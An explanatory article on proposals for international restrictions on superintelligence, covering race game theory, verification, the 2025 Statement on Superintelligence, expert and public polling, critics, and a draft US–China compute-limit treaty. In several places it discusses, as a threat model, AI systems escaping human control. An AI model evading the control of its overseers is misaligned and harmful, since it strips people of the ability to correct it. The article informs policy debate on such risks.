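# International restrictions on advanced AI that last until there is scientific consensus and broad support

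## Why countries would restrict AI together, and the parts of an agreement

International restrictions on advanced AI are agreements under which countries would jointly forbid or limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would keep such a restriction in place until scientists broadly agree that the development can go ahead safely and until it has broad support. A public statement on superintelligence from October 2025 set the same two conditions. No such agreement exists for AI as of December 2026, but countries have jointly restricted nuclear tests, chemical and biological weapons, whaling, Arctic fishing and ozone-depleting chemicals. Some of those treaties include rules for deciding when a restriction ends.

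Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers only economically relevant domains, so a system could meet the second definition but not the first. No released model meets either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

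Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that xAI's Grok 4 of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, though it marks the Grok figure as speculative. Training on that scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to find and count, so a draft US–China agreement sets its limits in FLOP. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger because, as Scher and colleagues concede, better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute over time.

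Unilateral advancement means that one company or state pushes ahead while others would prefer to wait. Those who wait still share the danger, because an AI system that escapes human control threatens every country, including those that did not help build it. People disagree about how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues, who think it is very large, cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

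A country that holds back alone loses its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. They expect a joint US–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere to last until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Competitive pressure also stops any one company from slowing by itself, according to a 2026 petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, which Axios reported on in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

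A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than its original lead. Followers learn much from the leader's work, and they have less left to learn from it as the gap closes. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower who starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up with a halted leader. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the twelve months is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

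### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two countries each choose to pause or to race. Gan assigns payoffs to the four combinations of choices. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets all 4. A catastrophe destroys all of this value, and its chance is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and racing alone gives 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

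The middle column of the table follows this recipe. The right-hand column changes one number, the chance of catastrophe when a single country races, from 20% to 40%.

| Choices | Country A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Country A's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the 20% figure, A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and each gets 1.0 even though a joint pause would have given each 2.5. With the 40% figure, A still does better by racing if B races, but does better by pausing if B pauses (2.5 against 2.2). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each side would pause if it were sure that the other had paused,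 and a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Gan's recipe, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the lone racer's risk passes 34%.

So the disagreement over whether countries can cooperate is largely about how dangerous it is to win the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Its formula for a country's security subtracts a multiple of the rival's capability from the country's own, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI a future one. Any pause that the rival does not match therefore makes the country less secure. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it assumes from the start that winning carries no such danger.

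*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from an assumption shared by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to overpower great powers would also be disastrous for its builder if it slipped out of control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow democracy at home. On this view winning is much less attractive, and the paper gives joint restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and pausing alone 0. (These values follow the paper's text, because two cells of its printed table seem to be swapped.) The result is an assurance game, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also arrives at an assurance game, but with a smaller gap between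 joint restraint (5) and racing alone (3).

Even a government that accepts the danger can end up racing. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China builds one if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so racing is the smaller risk. An agreement would have to reduce the 20% chance that China builds superintelligence.

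Roussel and colleagues work out which game applies using the perceived harm of losing control, the winner's advantage, the size of the lead and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. When the perceived harm is low and the countries are nearly level, both race. Greater perceived harm produces an assurance game, and if it is very high, each country does best to pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake. Although two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement, Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium (a halt that is meant to be reviewed, unlike a permanent ban) currently looks limited. They argue that this room is growing as fear of losing control grows.

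Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two companies that care only about profit. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At moderate risk, the companies may settle into either racing or restraint, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research favours restraint but never eliminates the racing outcome. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

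### What verification has to achieve

Verification is how parties check that others are complying, and what it must do differs between the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is always tempted to cheat, so monitoring has to expose a secret programme while the other side can still respond. The parties fear breakout, in which one of them abandons a restriction, openly or secretly, to gain a lead before others can react.

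Suppose the follower in Gan's model breaks out and needs twelve months to overtake the leader. If inspectors find the programme in time, the leader restarts and the follower gets 1.0, the same as in an open race. Otherwise, the follower gets 3.2. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, cheating yields 2.5 on average, the same as pausing honestly. Fairly mediocre monitoring can therefore deter a government that weighs these odds correctly. It offers much less protection against one that miscalculates, since 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed.

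The follower's twelve-month catch-up time also shrinks during the pause, because countries keep installing chips and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. A shorter catch-up time calls for more intensive monitoring, which costs more. After month 18.9 in Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. This is a problem for a restriction that is supposed to last until scientists agree, however long they take. Since the growth of compute shortens the catch-up time, an agreement that also capped the number of chips should hold for longer.

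In an assurance game, neither country wants to cheat if the other is complying. Verification only has to reassure each country that the other is complying, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it could do so while being far from perfect. How reliable it must be depends on the payoffs. With their numbers, a country should pause if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other is pausing too. In the assurance game in the table above, where pausing together beats racing alone by only 0.3, it has to be more than two-thirds sure. Their optimism about verification therefore depends on their view that racing is extremely dangerous.

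Inspection can also give away secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be mild for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that states can keep separate from their military computing. They add that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this.

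### The competition in December 2026

American companies lead, and they often overtake one another. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely cited index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Epoch's capabilities index, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from about three months to nine. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, based on models that anyone can download. On December 3 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's longer record, which runs to December 2025, shows Chinese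 models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. All of these figures compare released models, and Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This matters for any agreement because Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer a company can hide its newest capabilities.

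AI now does a growing share of AI research, which makes a lead measured in months harder to interpret. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. Human researchers still direct the process. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, ETV Bharat reported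 in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Nobody has settled how large a lead would make the United States comfortable with slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer beyond "the larger, the better". If a larger lead is always better, widening it will not make a pause more likely.

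### The parts of a restricting agreement

Any agreement of this kind has to settle eight matters, whether it concerns AI, whales or nuclear tests.

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| What is restricted | Which activities does the agreement forbid or limit, and how does it define them? |
| Who must join | Which states must become parties (states bound by the agreement), and how many must ratify before its entry into force, the point at which it becomes binding? |
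| Verification | How do parties check that others are complying? |
| Response to violations | What may the others do about a cheat, and how quickly? |
| Non-parties | How do parties treat states that stay outside? |
| Withdrawal | May a party leave, and after how much notice? |
| Lifting conditions | What test must the activity pass before the restriction loosens or ends, and who judges? |
| Default rule | If the parties cannot agree, does the restriction continue or lapse? |

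Several of these parts depend on one another. Verification does little good if the other parties respond only after a cheater has overtaken them. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave after a notice period, and if that period is short, the party can lawfully leave and get ahead before the others can respond. Countries outside the agreement matter because a pause between two leaders lasts only until a third developer catches up. Scher and colleagues would encourage these countries to join by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use export controls and sanctions if that failed.

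The lifting conditions and the default rule largely determine what happens to a restriction that is meant to last until people agree. A scientific-consensus condition requires broad agreement among relevant experts that the activity can be done safely. A broad-support condition requires the agreement of the public, most states, or both. Public and state agreement can differ, since governments may consent to something their voters oppose. Each condition needs someone with the authority to declare it met.

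Progress towards meeting the scientific-consensus condition also changes countries' incentives. If the chance of catastrophe in Gan's recipe falls to zero in every case, the payoff is 4.2 for racing alone and 2.8 for a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma with twice the temptation of the original. Countries that kept to a pause out of fear would have more reason to cheat as evidence of safety came in, possibly well before the experts had formally agreed.

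The default rule determines what happens if the experts or the states remain divided, which is more likely than agreement. If the restriction continues until everyone agrees to lift it, a single holdout can keep it in force for decades. If it instead lapses unless everyone renews it, any country that wants to race can end it by refusing to renew.

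## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The institute is a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that AI outperform all humans at most such tasks, so a prohibition based on its definition would take effect sooner.

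Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, signed at the launch, as did the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The institute also recruited well outside the field, as Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Members of the public could also sign, and more than 50,000 people had done so by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, covered the statement in its newsletter soon after the launch. By late July 2026 the count had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

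In March 2023, the institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, more than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who later founded his own AI company. That letter would have stopped work on every new frontier model, whereas the 2025 statement covers only superintelligence. Labs could have resumed training after the minimum period in the 2023 letter, but the 2025 prohibition has no end date and would by default continue until both conditions hold.

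The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 call between the pause letter and a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The 2023 statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and proposed no policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but none of them was among the launch signatories of the 2025 call.

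Russell denies that the 2025 text is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a little hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", though medicine has a similar rule that nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. The statement, however, names no regulator. In March 2026 a coalition that included trade unions and religious groups issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats both conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). As the newspaper describes it, the declaration names no regulator either.

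### What the two conditions leave open

"Scientific consensus" raises the question of who counts as a scientist. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but many of them would profit from a decision to go ahead. University researchers are more independent but often lack access to the newest models. Experts in other fields arguably count too, because the harm could come through war or economic collapse. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, found that a majority of US national security experts judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Few of these experts, however, could judge whether a particular training method works.

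"Broad" presumably means less than unanimous, but it could mean 60% or 95%.

The next words, "will be done", set a stronger test than "can be done". Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a race would use it. Taken literally, the condition also covers how developers behave and how well governments supervise them, and computer scientists have no special expertise in either.

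The signatories disagree about what "safely" requires. Bengio wants scientists to determine how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through the system's own aims or through malicious use, a standard few technologies could meet. The blogger thezvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. "Controllably" is ambiguous about who would have control. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed one government would be controllable, but every other government would have reason to fear it.

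The phrase "strong public buy-in" is similarly unclear. The public could be the voters of the country that builds the system or the population of the world. Buy-in suggests active support rather than a lack of protest, but governments could measure it by polls, referendums or votes in parliament, and the results could easily differ. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said at the launch that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "we did", referring to the institute's survey of 2,000 adults in the United States.

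Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defends this vagueness by arguing that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander likewise argues that a statement of shared values can come first and detailed plans later. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and the statement's most prominent critic, answers that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Ball is right about that, and the comparison also fails because a ban on child labour does not need a rule for when it ends. Such a rule makes up most of the superintelligence statement, so leaving it undefined leaves open most of what the signatories agreed to.

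### What experts think about the risk

Large expert surveys measure how likely researchers think a disaster is, which is related to the statement's first condition but not the same. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best known of these surveys in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. It included a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

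Whether answers like these could satisfy the condition depends on the threshold for an acceptable risk. If researchers must put the risk below 5%, no more than half qualify, because the median is 5%. That is not a majority, let alone a consensus. Hardly anyone would call a 9% chance of extinction safe, but even a 10% threshold would leave the share short of two-thirds. On the 2023 question that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher, so 62% would qualify.

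Whoever picks the respondents could also largely determine the verdict. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the same question. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had improved considerably, so the gap is weak evidence of which group is right.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. With pragmatic safety measures in place, five risks still exceeded 10%. These figures sound worse than those of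 2023 partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is much lower. A financial loss above $100 billion or a million deaths is enough. The five risks also include environmental harm and inequality, which have little to do with losing control of a superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050.

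An international prohibition would need a consensus across countries, and the evidence on this is limited. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Several in Germany and Britain sounded similarly sceptical. The paper describes these comparisons as speculative. Some leading Chinese scientists, however, are openly worried. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao on "existential risks", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Sceptics would also be hard to count when measuring consensus, because a researcher who thinks superintelligence is impossible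 has no reason to hold a view on whether building it would be safe.

### Who could declare a consensus

Two international bodies already summarise what scientists know about AI. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report. The British government chose Bengio to chair it, and the UN, the EU, the OECD and about 30 countries nominate its advisory panel. More than 100 experts synthesise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them, but they make no policy recommendations.

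They do, however, describe how far experts agree. The January 2025 edition recorded a broad consensus that AI at the time was not capable enough to escape human control, and wide disagreement about whether it would be within several years. Lord Hunt, a former British minister who backs the statement's two conditions, points out in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the latest edition still warns of systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio also signed the statement, so governments that want to go ahead with superintelligence could object to him as the judge of when the prohibition should end.

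The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, and it did so in February 2026 over American objections. The panel's annual summary of the evidence must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. Its mandate excludes military AI.

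Either body could report that experts broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe, but under their present mandates that finding would have no legal effect. Governments would have to write a treaty to give it legal effect, and they would first have to agree on which body should make the finding. The UN panel has the wider membership, but one of the two leading AI powers opposed its appointment. The exclusion of military AI is also a serious handicap, since the hope of a military advantage is one of the main reasons to race.

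### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with its statement. The American communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, with a line on what its proponents promise and its critics fear. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% did not want it developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or did not want it at all, and 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

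In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of respondents said "never", and only about 34% chose the conditional option, which resembles the statement. Another 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", and about 11% accepted development through normal business processes, which is arguably the status quo too. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" counts that 11% and everyone who was unsure.

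The 30% who say never matter for the second condition. If scientists declared superintelligence safe and everyone waiting for proof then accepted its development, they and the 16% who already accepted it would make up half the population. Adding the 16% whose views the pollster classed as ambiguous would bring the total to about two-thirds, and going further would mean persuading people who now say never. Among respondents who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% chose either "never" or "only once it is safe", against 49% of those who scored low, so the people who say never are not simply uninformed.

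The same poll also shows how easily people agree with whatever a pollster proposes. When asked about each approach separately, 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and light regulation "like software" was also among the three most popular approaches. Of the respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was the most popular approach in that group. Questions that make people choose between policies are therefore more informative.

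The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked both kinds of question in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters conducted in June 2026. Other American pollsters took up the subject in September. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the pace of AI development in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

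| US poll, 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Same poll | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| Same poll | The same ban, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
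| Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos, September | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Data for Progress, via Common Dreams, September | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which of four options comes closest to what US companies should do? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

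The first two rows come from the same respondents, but the drop from 82% to 21% is weaker evidence against a conditional prohibition than it may appear. The ban in the second row covers every system more powerful than today's, which is much more than the statement asks for. The competing standards would also have required companies to stop AI from evading human control, so voters could choose them and still get most of what the 82% wanted. Americans seem to want somebody to guarantee control and would rather not stop AI progress in general to get it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another poll from September 2026, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% thought the pace too fast, while slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important.

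In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% of voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, a narrower margin than any of the domestic safety measures received.

Very little polling on this question comes from China. The nearest equivalent is a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, in which 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI and 35% supported one, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. In an American poll on the same question, roughly 60% were in favour. Even so, 85% of the Chinese students wanted their government to regulate AI, according to the Alignment Forum's version of the *Survey*. The students are a small and unrepresentative part of the Chinese public, and they answered before AI agents became widespread.

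Broader surveys find the Chinese public far more positive about AI than the American public. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against fewer than 45% in the United States, according to Stanford University figures cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The article suggests that some of this optimism may be fear of being left behind, among people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s. The South China Morning Post reported a University College London survey in which fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make jobs harder to find. None of these questions mentions superintelligence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which polled 1,000 people in each of nine countries including China, concentrated on military AI. If attitudes toward superintelligence follow the same pattern, the public-support condition could be met in China years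 before it is met in the United States. A treaty would then have to specify whether a lack of public support in one country could keep the restriction in force for both.

### Whether the conditions can ever be met

Ball objects mainly to the first condition. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence forever. He objects to a prohibition "until proven safe" because he cannot see how existing research could continue under it. The worry is that scientists may be able to learn whether a superintelligence is controllable only by experimenting on one, or on something very close to it, in which case the prohibition would forbid the research that could end it.

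One reply, from a commentator whom thezvi quotes, is that developers can establish safety before they build, as they must for other technologies. Engineers can do this for bridges because they understand the physics in advance, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. A better reply is that the statement does not restrict weaker systems, so researchers can test control methods on those and see whether they keep working as capability grows. But a method might fail only once the system is smarter than the people checking it. Scientists might then conclude that they cannot know whether a method works on superintelligence without trying it, and the prohibition would continue. A signatory who expects a failure to be fatal would consider this the right outcome, while someone who thinks the danger is modest would consider it effectively a permanent ban.

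Supporters also point out that critics who think superintelligence is many years away should not expect the prohibition to affect them soon. This was more reassuring in October 2025 than it is now, because AI is now accelerating AI research. Nobody can be sure in advance what a training run will produce, so a regulator would have to set the limit some distance below superintelligence, and frontier models are getting closer to that limit.

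A consensus test also gives power to dissenters. One reader of the blog post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, would have passed both tests. Under a two-thirds rule, the 38% of researchers who in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of disaster could block lifting the ban. Supporters can fairly answer that a large minority of experts who expect a serious chance of extinction ought to be able to do so. A minority that no evidence would persuade is a harder problem, and there could be one on either side. A panel stacked with industry scientists could declare consensus too early, and one stacked with committed opponents could withhold it forever.

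Many scientists think the effort is misdirected because they do not share the fear behind it. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and has for years dismissed talk of AI wiping out humanity. A July 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion made a version of this case. It argues that intelligence is a bundle of skills rather than a single quantity on which machines could overtake people. It also argues that programs have helped to write programs for decades, that every process of improvement eventually levels off, and that AI systems will not spontaneously develop goals of their own.

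The essay replied to Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, who had argued for an international prohibition in Persuasion a month earlier. Miotti says that engineers grow AI systems from data and cannot read their inner workings, and he cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. The sceptical essay is weakest on this point, because it assumes that the reasoning chatbots display shows how they actually work. It is probably right that self-improvement cannot accelerate forever, but that is little comfort if progress levels off far above human ability. METR's measurements at Anthropic also suggest that AI's contribution has already gone beyond the routine automation the essay describes. Bengio's own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which Scher and colleagues quote from 2023, was 20%, and someone who thought the true figure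 was a fifth of that could still refuse to proceed.

Waiting could also mean losing benefits from AI. The essay gives the example of a virus that someone designs with AI. The same systems might produce a vaccine against it, or one against all such viruses, and a ban could prevent both. AI might also help with climate change or an approaching asteroid. In the institute's own poll, 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The institute answers that specialised, controllable tools, which the statement would not restrict, can deliver most of these benefits. Nobody has shown how much of the benefit such tools would deliver. If they would deliver nearly all of it, a long prohibition would offer protection while sacrificing little, but if some diseases can be overcome only with superintelligence, people will die because of each year of delay.

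Ball also argues that stopping every country from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he fears could be worse than the risk itself. Miotti thinks ordinary statecraft would be enough. The most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Members could respond to a violator with export controls and sanctions. Miotti concedes that this opportunity may close within years as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks. The prohibition might therefore become unenforceable before there is scientific consensus.

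In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position that fits neither camp. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that this automation will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations, which change slowly, to set the pace of AI's effects. Their priorities are reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. Governments could do this work with or without a prohibition, and without waiting for scientists to agree about superintelligence.

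## A draft US–China agreement to limit AI training and research

Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, have drafted a treaty to show what a prohibition like the one in the superintelligence statement could look like. Their November 2025 draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. They describe its numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

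Under Article I, parties may not develop superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance towards it. The treaty text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is narrower than the definition in the accompanying paper. No regulator could safely test for that ability, so in practice the agreement relies more on numerical limits than on the definition. Article II presumes that anyone who trains an AI beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

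Article III creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts only when all its members agree. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Each Council member can veto the body's decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

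### The limits on training

| Training compute | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
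| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The 10²³ limit covers post-training, which developers do after a model's initial training, for example to improve its reasoning. It also covers any training of a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for download. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they could try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

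Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the main ceiling allows, and Grok 4 about 500 times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took three times as much. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below these models to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that set a firm ceiling. This one is the strictest, and the others set theirs at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The technical body could exempt specific uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the US or China could veto an exemption.

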